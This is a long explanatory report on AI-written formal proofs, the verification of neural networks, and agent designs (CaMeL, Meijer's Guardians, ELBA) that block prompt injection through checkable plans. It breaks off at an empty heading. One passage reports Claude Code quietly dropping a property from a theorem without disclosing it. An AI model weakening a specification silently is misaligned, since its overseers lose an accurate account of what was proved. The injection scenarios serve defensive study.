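A language model often produces text that looks right but is wrong. This matters much less in a proof, because the proof assistant checks every step. Suppose a model has to prove that the invoice program's next payment, of a euros, keeps the month's total within the cap, and it tries to prove this from a ≤ 2,000. The step fails because the goal is spent + a ≤ 2,000. The model receives the error message, looks for a fact it overlooked, such as a test of the new total earlier in the program, and tries again. For this reason, Kleppmann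 (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof scripts one of the best uses of language models. The checker doesn't need to trust the model, just as Necula and Lee's kernel didn't need to trust the supplier of a packet filter.

The method works better when errors come back quickly. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a project to build a cryptographic library with a security proof. One of the larger proof files took about 85 seconds to compile, and a tool that let the model test single steps cut the wait to seconds.

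Very long proofs also need coordination. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a group of Claude agents wrote a computer-checkable version of the theorem's proof. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of the theorem statements, which they used to decide what to prove next.

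### A compiler pass and a garbage collector

CertiCoq is a verified compiler that translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its passes names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "y := g(x); return f(y)". *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code to prove that this pass preserves the behaviour of programs. Experts had already spent several months inventing a proof technique and writing a 5,294-line proof for a closely related pass. Claude Code first tried to finish an abandoned human attempt at the new proof and got stuck. After Paraskevopoulou told it to start again and follow the structure of the older proof, it produced 7,783 lines in about 96 hours.

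Paraskevopoulou decided which part to tackle next, explained in ordinary language how the two proofs corresponded, and reviewed the results. The first version of the main theorem lacked a feature that the rest of the proof needed, and Claude Code added it only after she pointed this out. She also corrected two commands by hand. She supervised the work between other tasks and did not log her hours, so the 96 hours do not measure human labour.

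Her most worrying observation concerned programs that run forever. The older proof handles them by showing that a translated program takes at least as many steps as the original. This is not true of the new pass, because a function call that takes three steps in the source language may take only two after translation. Claude Code produced this counterexample, but removed the step count from the theorem without reporting the problem. A proof assistant cannot detect such a change, because the weaker theorem is true. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem, and the finished proof covers only programs that stop.

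*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) reports on a harder kind of task, repairing a proof after the program has changed. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer uses. It often examines only the newest objects. The original proof assumed that no older object points to a newer one, which is true as long as programs never modify existing data. The developers then extended the collector to support programs that modify data. In these programs, an old object could hold the only pointer to a new one, and the collector might miss that pointer, so the extended version keeps a list of pointers from old objects to new ones.

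OpenAI's Codex proposed replacing the false assumption with the condition that every pointer from an older object to a newer one is on the list. Wang judged this the right condition, and Codex repaired the proofs that depended on it. Rocq accepted the main theorem, but a later audit found the old assumption still among the conditions that connected the theorem to the C code. With that assumption in place, the result would have excluded the programs the extension was for. The review was manageable because the theorem statements and definitions are far shorter than the proofs. Wang does not claim a measured speed-up.

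### Turning tests into theorems

Both projects started from a specification that experts had already largely worked out. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to get simple specifications without that work. Together with Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, Anthropic took 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on enormous numbers of generated inputs. Each library comes with small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions. Such a test already implies a specification, namely that no input should make it crash. The project converted the tests automatically into formal statements of roughly this form:

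for every input x smaller than 64 MB: run(P, x) ends normally

P is the compiled test program, including the library code it uses. A formal model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor, a design with a comparatively simple set of instructions, defines what "run" means. A normal end means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 2^500,000,000 inputs below the limit, while a proof covers them all. Claude proved such statements for 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

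The proofs are very long. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Since one line of C usually compiles to several instructions, these proofs are probably much longer relative to the source code than seL4's, although they prove far less.

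Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find bugs that make it crash. Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, some for years, and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Certifying compilers such as Touchstone could not handle existing C code like libexpat's. Claude's proofs are about the machine code, so nobody had to rewrite the libraries in another language.

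A library can still give wrong answers without crashing. Proving the answers right requires a specification of what they should be, which some software has. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. OpenNET also reports that Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, and that the project applied Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, to it. An agent could run its programs in a verified interpreter, but a proof that the interpreter works correctly would not show that an invoice program running in it keeps to the spending cap.

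### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind aimed to prove a stronger property than the absence of crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that the company's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, a messaging app, down to the machine instructions. A secure encryption protocol can still fail because of a mistake in the program that implements it. A proof about the compiled program covers such mistakes, including any that the compiler introduced.

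The agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean, by Kohli and Chaudhuri's count. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million, perhaps because it counts more files. The proofs cover a test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, not Signal's whole code library. They also cover only the security properties the DeepMind team specified, as Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) points out. DeepMind has published the proofs, so others can check them and judge whether the properties are the right ones.

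### Which costs have fallen

Writing proofs now takes far less human labour. A researcher who writes for zkSecurity had wanted for about ten years to try writing assembly code together with its proof, but was put off by the manual work of writing both, which agents now do.

The saving depends on the task, and few projects measured it. The clearest figure comes from Theorem's *lf-lean*, which translated all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean. A program generated the specification for each translation from the original text, and AI models then produced 97% of the verified translations without help. Theorem puts the human effort at about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, a 350-fold reduction. But Theorem has a commercial interest in its estimate of the manual work, and few real projects can generate all their specifications automatically. The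 CertiCoq proof took four days instead of several months, but there was an existing proof to copy from. Neither comparison includes the cost of running the models.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with both, but the projects above support their claim. The cheapest proofs were those that already had a usable specification, either a set of tests or a text to translate. An office that wants to verify its invoice assistant has neither. AI can propose conditions, as Codex did for the garbage collector, but a person has to judge whether they express what the office wants, because a correct proof can be worthless if the specification is wrong.

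Formal models of machines also still take work. Most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and with glibc, a more complicated standard C library than the one in Anthropic's proofs. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the version glibc selected for the x86 processor used in that work. Every proof about a complete run has to account for that routine, because glibc calls it before the program's own code starts.

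Two security teams, Zellic and V12, started building an x86 model with AI assistance in mid-September 2026. By the end of October they had published it along with a proof that covers every run of one small program. The proof assumes that the program runs on a specific processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. So AI has reduced the work of building models as well as proofs. Many proofs can share one model, but each new platform needs its own.

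Python is a bigger job because it has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy the standard Python interpreter into Lean function by function. The agents tested each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November they had written 613,318 lines and covered 16% of the interpreter. The tests make it likely, but don't prove, that the copies match the original. A model of the invoice assistant's world would also have to include the bank's payment system, which the office may not be able to test as freely.

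If anything, proofs have become longer. Nobody needs to read them, but a computer has to check them, which takes time and memory. The developer of *libshrincs* used a machine with 64 GB of memory, which was often only enough for one agent to run Rocq at a time. A library's users can check a long proof once and then run the code as often as they like, but an agent that had to prove every action safe would need that time and memory for each action.

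The work of keeping proofs up to date, which stalled the automatic proof of the eBPF verifier's arithmetic, is harder to assess. In the CertiGC project, an AI agent repaired a proof after a deep change to the program, but an expert was watching. The *libshrincs* project has two proofs that share a specification, so changing the specification may mean updating both. Its developer thinks no cryptographic library in real use should depend on one company's model for such repairs, but has not yet tested whether models that anyone can download and run can make them.

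## Can the model itself be built to be verifiable?

AI models can now write long proofs about other programs, but nobody has comparable proofs about the models themselves. A neural network is a program that mostly multiplies and adds its inputs using fixed numbers called parameters. If someone could prove that the network inside an agent always behaves acceptably, the agent might not need a gate or a restricted language.

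### What a proof about a network establishes

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define verification as proving that every input x in a chosen region X gives an output with a required property ψ:

for all x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

Here f is the function that the network computes. Researchers have mostly studied local robustness. For example, if a network correctly recognizes a stop sign in a photo, X might contain every image whose colour values differ from the photo's by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The property is that the network answers "stop sign" for every image in X.

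The most common building block is the ReLU unit, which replaces a negative number with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a tiny network receives an invoice amount x, between 0 and 2 thousand euros, and computes the payment y:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

The network pays invoices of up to 1,000 euros in full and pays 1,000 euros for larger ones. The office wants a proof that no payment exceeds 1,500 euros.

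The method that takes the least compute, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each unit in turn. The range for h₁ is 0 to 2, and the range for h₂ is 0 to 1, so the largest possible y is 2 − 0 = 2 and the smallest is 0 − 1 = −1. This range is sound because it contains every possible payment, but it is three times as wide as the true range of 0 to 1 and doesn't prove the limit. The upper bound is too high because it combines h₁ = 2, which requires an invoice of 2,000 euros, with h₂ = 0, which requires an invoice of at most 1,000.

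Splitting the region into smaller pieces helps:

| Invoice x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

No piece allows a payment above 1.5, so the proof is complete.

CROWN avoids much of the splitting by tracking how each unit depends on the original input. It uses the inequality ReLU(z) ≥ λz, which holds for any λ between 0 and 1. In the example, h₁ always equals x, so y ≤ x − λ(x − 1). Setting λ = 0 gives only y ≤ 2, while λ = 1 gives the exact limit, y ≤ 1. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for the best λ for each unit.

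Bounds loosen quickly as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's calculations with intervals to save memory, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem according to whether each uncertain unit outputs zero, but n such units can produce 2^n cases.

### How hard the problem is in theory

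A verifier can search a region of inputs for one that gives a forbidden output. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with exact arithmetic and linear conditions on inputs and outputs. A program can quickly check a proposed bad input, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains hard even if the parameters take only three values. Sälzer and Lange consider it unlikely that anyone will find a useful class of networks for which the problem is easy.

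Recurrent networks, which feed their results back in as new inputs, are even harder to verify. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any computer program if it has unlimited precision and running time. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, so no algorithm can verify these networks in general. If the number of rounds has a fixed limit, a verifier can treat the rounds as layers of an ordinary network.

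Today's language models are transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a related kind of transformer that reads a text and accepts or rejects it. In the model that theorists usually use, no algorithm can determine, for every such transformer, whether there is any text it accepts. If the transformer's numbers have a fixed size, as in real computers, an algorithm can determine this, but in some of the cases studied, provably no algorithm can do so quickly for every transformer.

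Limiting the text's length also makes the question decidable but not practical to answer, as with Melo and colleagues' networks. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without examining its parameters, may have to try every possible text. Practical verification therefore needs inputs with a structure that the verifier can exploit.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

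These are worst cases, and verifiers often do much better. Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

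The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it, each concerning small changes to one picture. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

Results for transformers were much weaker. The competition's two image-recognition transformers were deliberately small, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, which allowed each colour value to change by at most 1 out of 255. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200. But the α,β-CROWN team, which designed this test, had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the test would rarely expose a false proof. Elsewhere in the competition, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

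Verification is most useful when a few numbers capture all the input a network needs. ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. The properties to be verified cover whole ranges of flight situations rather than small changes to one example. Some of the original checks took days. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks with a time limit of under two minutes per check.

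In one set of problems, a language model turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network classified them, for example by whether a user was asking if they were talking to a machine. The network should classify correctly every point in a box around different phrasings of the same sentence. The best verifiers proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662. They verified only the small network, which had about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

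The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Many also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas a real network rounds its results. Tools have to provide the input that causes any violation they report, but they don't yet have to provide a proof when they report that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues want to require this eventually, so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself. The need may grow as AI writes more of these tools. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code.

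### The accuracy lost by certifiable networks

An accurate network can be almost impossible to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network that recognized 99.47% of handwritten digits and resisted nearly all the attacks they tried. But a verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the quantity that training minimizes. One method, MTL-IBP, uses this loss:

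loss = α × (worst loss the interval bounds allow) + (1 − α) × (loss on the worst input an attack finds)

A larger α puts more weight on tight bounds and less on performance on real inputs. On the handwritten digits, a simpler version of certified training reached 98.87% accuracy, and a verifier could certify 98.26% of the images, a difference of 0.61 percentage points.

The loss is much greater for harder tasks. Ladner and colleagues give figures for state-of-the-art networks on CIFAR-10, which consists of small photos in ten categories, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

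| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

For comparison, *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) lists a standard type of network with 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss is therefore about 10 percentage points for the smaller change and 37 for the larger one. The comparison is rough because the networks have different designs. Part of the loss also comes from making the network robust, which tends to reduce accuracy even when nobody tries to prove that it is robust.

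Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that better training settings improved many published results. But for the larger changes to input images, the field has made little progress since interval-based training began. They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at results on the test images, which makes the networks seem better than they are.

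### From images to language models

Robustness is easy to specify for images, because a tiny change in colour shouldn't change the answer. Text has no equivalent rule, because a small edit such as changing "do not pay" to "do pay" should change what the invoice assistant does, while two very different emails may contain the same request.

*Beyond Red-Teaming*, a 2026 paper, examines guardrail classifiers, which are models meant to recognize harmful requests before an agent acts on them. It defines regions in the classifiers' internal representations of harmful requests and checks whether the classifiers label every point in those regions as harmful. Classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B did not. The counterexamples are points inside the model, and finding them did not involve writing a prompt that would get past the classifier.

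The same work also includes probabilistic guarantees. With a cautious threshold, they covered 100% of the probability for BERT, 98% for GPT-2 and 80% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama. These figures depend on a statistical model of harmful requests, but a fraudster searching for an email that works need not follow that model.

Another option is to limit how sensitive the whole network can be. A K-Lipschitz network satisfies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K|x − x′| for all inputs, so a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this constraint certifies only very small regions and interferes with the selective attention that makes transformers powerful.

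*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic. It says that the main verification methods still apply only to small networks, but predicts that they will eventually handle individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Even then, someone would have to state a useful property of the invoice assistant's model in a form that a verifier can check.

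### Replacing the network with a readable program

A developer can also train a network and then replace it with something easier to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) was an early demonstration of this on simple games and control problems. Its method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree chooses an action through a series of questions such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?". As the tree plays, VIPER records the action the network would have taken in each situation, then trains the next tree on those actions. Situations in which a wrong move would do more harm get more weight.

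Researchers proved that a decision tree for a simplified version of the video game Pong never loses, and that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. They also proved robustness properties of a third tree, which plays the Atari version of Pong. All three trees performed as well as the neural networks they replaced.

The trees could be simple because they received a few numbers that somebody had already chosen as important, the positions and speeds of objects, instead of raw images. An invoice assistant would need similar inputs, such as the supplier and whether the goods had arrived, but extracting these from emails is much of what the office wants a language model to do.

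Belief-desire-intention languages take the opposite route, in which a programmer writes the decision-maker by hand. The agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans that say what to do in which circumstances. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed one such language, Gwendolen, along with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of the agent. In simplified notation, a plan for the invoice assistant might be:

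```
new invoice(s, a) : believe approved(s) and believe affordable(a)
    → pay(s, a)
```

The model checker can try every combination of beliefs and confirm that the agent never pays a supplier unless it believes the supplier is approved. This proof covers only the agent's choices, so the agent could still pay a fraudster it wrongly believes is approved.

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2017), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to vehicles that drive in a convoy. They proved, for example, that a vehicle never starts to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. Checking the agent's code did not scale to the whole convoy, so they used a separate, more abstract model to check timing and the interaction between vehicles.

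That problem gets worse as an agent's job expands. Thirty independent yes-or-no beliefs have about a billion combinations, and the order in which they change adds more possibilities. A person also has to anticipate each situation and write a plan for it. This is reasonable for an agent that joins a convoy, which has a fixed procedure, but not for an assistant that handles whatever arrives in the mailbox.

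### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a far more ambitious use of readable programs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could find a way around any safeguard that merely seems to work, but that no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. They concluded that humans should demand proofs that powerful AI systems, and the hardware they run on, meet human requirements. Neural networks would still do the learning, but other AI tools would then extract what a network had learned, turn it into ordinary code and prove the code correct.

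*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-authored, tested the extraction step by automatically converting small recurrent networks into Python programs. The method succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. These tasks have short exact solutions, but it's unclear whether most of what a language model has learned has any compact form that a person or a verifier could use.

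*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out a more general framework, which doesn't depend on understanding the network. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

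For a system that controls a power grid, the certificate might prove that the probability of a blackout within a year is below one in a million. The AI could be completely opaque as long as the control program it proposed came with such a certificate. The framework also allows weaker versions of each part, so developers could start with rough models and partial guarantees. One of the main arguments for the framework is that AI can help write the models and proofs, which would otherwise take too much human labour. Critics doubt that anyone can write world models and specifications good enough for open-ended tasks.

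### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to demonstrate this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the framework paper, was the programme's first director. The original 2024 plan was to build tools for mathematical models and proofs, fund specialised AI systems to use them, and apply both to safety-critical work such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped success would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its proposals.

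In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of funding for specialised AI systems, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities a specialised team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus.

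Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new programme thesis in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million intended for specialised AI went to the tools instead. Her second reason for the new direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce verified software and other systems, and to help people check the specifications. It is due to end in 2027.

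Claude's proofs for hundreds of existing test programs support Dalrymple's forecast about general-purpose models. ARIA's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether specialised, verifiable AI systems could have worked, though it does suggest that they struggle to compete for funding with general models that keep improving. The loss of hope for an agreement on gatekeepers matters more for the original safety case, because a gatekeeper can't protect against an AI system whose developer chooses not to use one.

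The new thesis still includes neural networks. Ammann suggests that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable, but that AI could search for a certificate that is easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state of the system. If V has its minimum at the desired state and falls at every step, the system keeps moving towards that state. Training can find a suitable V, and a verifier then only has to check that V falls at every step.

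The 2026 competition included such a problem for a small drone with four rotors. Two tools settled all 80 properties, but the whole network had only 275 parameters. A small neural network approximated the real physics of the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only if that approximation is good enough.

### How far this can go for a general-purpose agent

Verifiers will probably handle much larger networks, but size is only part of the difficulty for the invoice assistant. Its inputs are arbitrary emails, and a faster verifier would still lack a definition of a genuine invoice. On present evidence, nobody can build a general-purpose language model with a useful proof about everything it might do, and no known architectural restriction would make this possible without giving up much of the model's generality.

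Restrictions on the model look more promising for small components with a few well-defined inputs. Ammann describes a control system in which an unverified main controller runs alongside a monitor and a simpler backup controller that takes over when necessary. The proof covers the behaviour of the combination, so the main controller can be as complex as its developers like. For the invoice assistant, the backup could simply hold the payment and ask a person. The monitor would have to receive each proposed payment in a form it can check, such as an account number and an amount, however the model arrived at it.

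## How do agents work when their actions must be written in a checkable language?

Several research groups and companies have built agents that must state their actions in a form a machine can check. Nobody proves anything about the language model itself. It writes a program or a tool call in a restricted notation, and software outside the model runs it only if it passes the check.

The designs differ in how much the model writes before a check runs, from a single call to a complete plan. They also differ in whether the model may read untrusted text, such as an email, before it writes that plan.

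### CaMeL: a plan from the request alone

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models, so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this division with information-flow control, which means labelling data by source and secrecy and restricting where labelled data may go. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe the parts. If someone asked the invoice assistant to pay this week's invoices, it would work roughly like this:

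1. A "privileged" model receives the request, but no emails, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and fetches the emails. It gives every value a label that records where the value came from and who may have access to it.
3. When the plan needs an amount or an account number from an email, a "quarantined" model reads the text. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed format.
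4. Before each tool call, a policy function for that tool examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

An email that contains instructions cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model finished writing the plan before the interpreter fetched the email. But the email can still supply a false account number. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default rejects any call whose arguments depend, even indirectly, on untrusted data. That would block every payment, since the invoice amount always comes from an email. The office would need its own policy function for payments, which might accept any amount within the cap but only accounts on the supplier list.

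CaMeL does most of its checking while the plan runs. Tallam and Miller point out that Python's dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to analyse a plan in advance, and recommend a smaller language with bounded loops and with labels built into its types. They also note that CaMeL assumes the user's request is harmless, although a user may paste in text that someone else wrote.

Tracking labels while a program runs can miss leaks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, explain that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if the bank balance is low. If the variable stays the same, the balance must be high, but the variable is still labeled public. They describe another leak outside the interpreter, where ordinary Python code retries a plan after a policy has blocked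 it. Whether the policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit. CaMeL has no theorem that rules out such leaks, and its developers called formalization a "crucial direction" for further work.

### Guardians of the Agents: checking the whole plan

CaMeL's plan comes from a trusted request, but nobody checks the plan before it starts. *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), by the computer scientist Erik Meijer, proposes adding that check. Meijer compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers prevent that attack by keeping commands and data strictly apart. Similarly, the model in Meijer's design writes a complete workflow of tool calls before it reads any data, using names to stand for results that don't exist yet. The workflow is written in JSON,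 a common text format for structured data. The system then verifies the whole workflow and runs it only if it passes.

Some of the rules restrict how data flows. For example, a rule might forbid any path that carries text from fetched emails into the body of a message sent outside the company. Existing tools that search ordinary programs for such paths can also search a workflow.

Other rules take the form of contracts. A precondition must hold before a tool call, and a postcondition holds after it. For the invoice assistant, the precondition of pay(s, a) would be:

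s ∈ Approved and spent + a ≤ 2,000

An SMT solver looks for values of s, a and spent that would let the workflow reach the payment while this condition is false. If the workflow pays without first comparing the new total with the cap, the solver quickly finds an example, such as an invoice for 2,001 euros in a month with no other spending. The system then rejects the workflow before the agent reads any email. If the workflow includes the comparison and the supplier lookup, the solver finds no such values and the workflow may run. Verification guarantees only that the workflow cannot skip the comparison, which still takes place during the run because the amounts are not known until then.

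Contracts are easy to get wrong. In one of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a single command that deletes every text file. The command satisfies the obvious postcondition, that foo.txt and bar.txt no longer exist. To fix this, Meijer adds a guarantee to the deletion tool's contract that files outside the requested pattern stay in place. But the solver would still accept the command unless the user's task also included a condition that all other files survive. Similarly, if an office specified only that "the Acme invoice is paid", a workflow that paid every invoice in the mailbox would satisfy the specification.

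Meijer expects some checks to remain at run time, just as Java checks array positions while a program runs. The article presents a design but no experiment, and Meijer concedes that nobody had formally measured how planning everything in advance affects an agent's answers. Nada Amin and others have since written an open-source verifier based on the design. In the 2026 talk *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer proposed writing business rules as Horn clauses, which are simple if-then rules like those in Datalog, and again using SMT solvers to check an agent's plans against them.

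*Soteria* (2026) describes a related system in which the model writes its plan as stages and conditional transitions in a small, purpose-built language. In one example, an airline's policy requires that, before cancelling a reservation, the agent confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. If a plan omits this step, the verifier rejects it before any tool runs, and the model must repair it. Conditions that depend on the customer's data are evaluated only during execution.

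### ELBA: programs that must pass a type check

An agent that plans everything in advance can't write new code in response to what it finds. ELBA, which Zhou and colleagues built to type-check agents' Haskell programs, removes this limit. The developer's code, also in Haskell, starts an agent by calling a function named `agent` and specifying a prompt, the functions the agent may use, and the type its program must have.

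For the invoice assistant, the developer could provide four functions:

```
invoices  :: Office [Invoice]
findPayee :: Account -> Office (Maybe Payee)
pay       :: Payee -> Euros -> Office ()
hold      :: Invoice -> Office ()
```

The symbol :: means "has the type". Office marks programs whose only effects on the world come from these four functions. The important type is Payee, because only findPayee can create a value of it. findPayee searches the list of approved suppliers and returns Nothing if the account is not on it. The function hold sets an invoice aside for a person.

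The agent might then write this program, which handles the most urgent invoices first:

```
do list <- invoices
   forM_ (sortOn dueDate list) (\inv -> do
     found <- findPayee (account inv)
     case found of
       Just payee -> pay payee (amount inv)
       Nothing    -> hold inv)
```

It passes the type check. The following version, which pays whatever account the invoice names, does not:

```
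do list <- invoices
   forM_ list (\inv -> pay (account inv) (amount inv))
```

The function `pay` requires a `Payee`, but `account inv` is only an `Account`. ELBA sends the compiler's error message back to the model, which tries again. Nothing has run yet, so the faulty program has not fetched the invoices. A program that tried to contact the bank through Haskell's ordinary network functions would also fail to compile, because those functions have the type `IO` instead of `Office`.

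The type check guarantees that every payment goes to an account that findPayee has returned. The program searches the supplier list and checks the monthly cap only while it runs, and the developer would build the cap check into pay. Suppose the mailbox contains invoices for 900, 700 and 500 euros, all from approved suppliers. The program passes the type check, pays the first two and then fails at the third because it would exceed the cap. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more expressive types could also cover resource limits. With such types, the compiler could require the agent's program to compare the new total with the cap, as Meijer's solver does.

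### How subagents inherit the policy

Each call to `agent` produces one program. To look at some data and then decide what to do, that program can call `agent` again and include the data in the new prompt. Haskell infers the required type from where the call appears. Inside an Office program, the new agent must also write an Office program, so the same policy applies to it.

The first agent can impose a stricter policy by asking for a narrower type. If it only needs a subagent to read an amount from a badly formatted invoice, it can ask for a value of type Euros. The subagent's program can then calculate but not pay anyone. The first agent cannot relax the policy, because an IO program cannot be used inside an Office program.

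Emails can therefore influence the code that a subagent writes, which CaMeL and Meijer's design do not allow. A misleading email could lead a subagent to pay an approved supplier for goods that nobody ordered, and the types above would permit it. To limit this influence, a developer can combine ELBA with LIO, a Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO gives each running program a label that depends on everything the program has read so far. Once the program has read a web page, for example, LIO stops it from taking actions that require the user's authority.

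This would soon make an agent useless if it had to read everything itself. LIO therefore lets a subagent read the untrusted text in a separate compartment and return its result in a sealed wrapper. The main agent can hand the wrapper to a tool without opening it, and the tool checks the label. This resembles CaMeL's split between two models, except that the subagent can still use any tools its label permits. The labels are checked at run time because the type check only ensures that the program goes through LIO.

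### The soundness theorem

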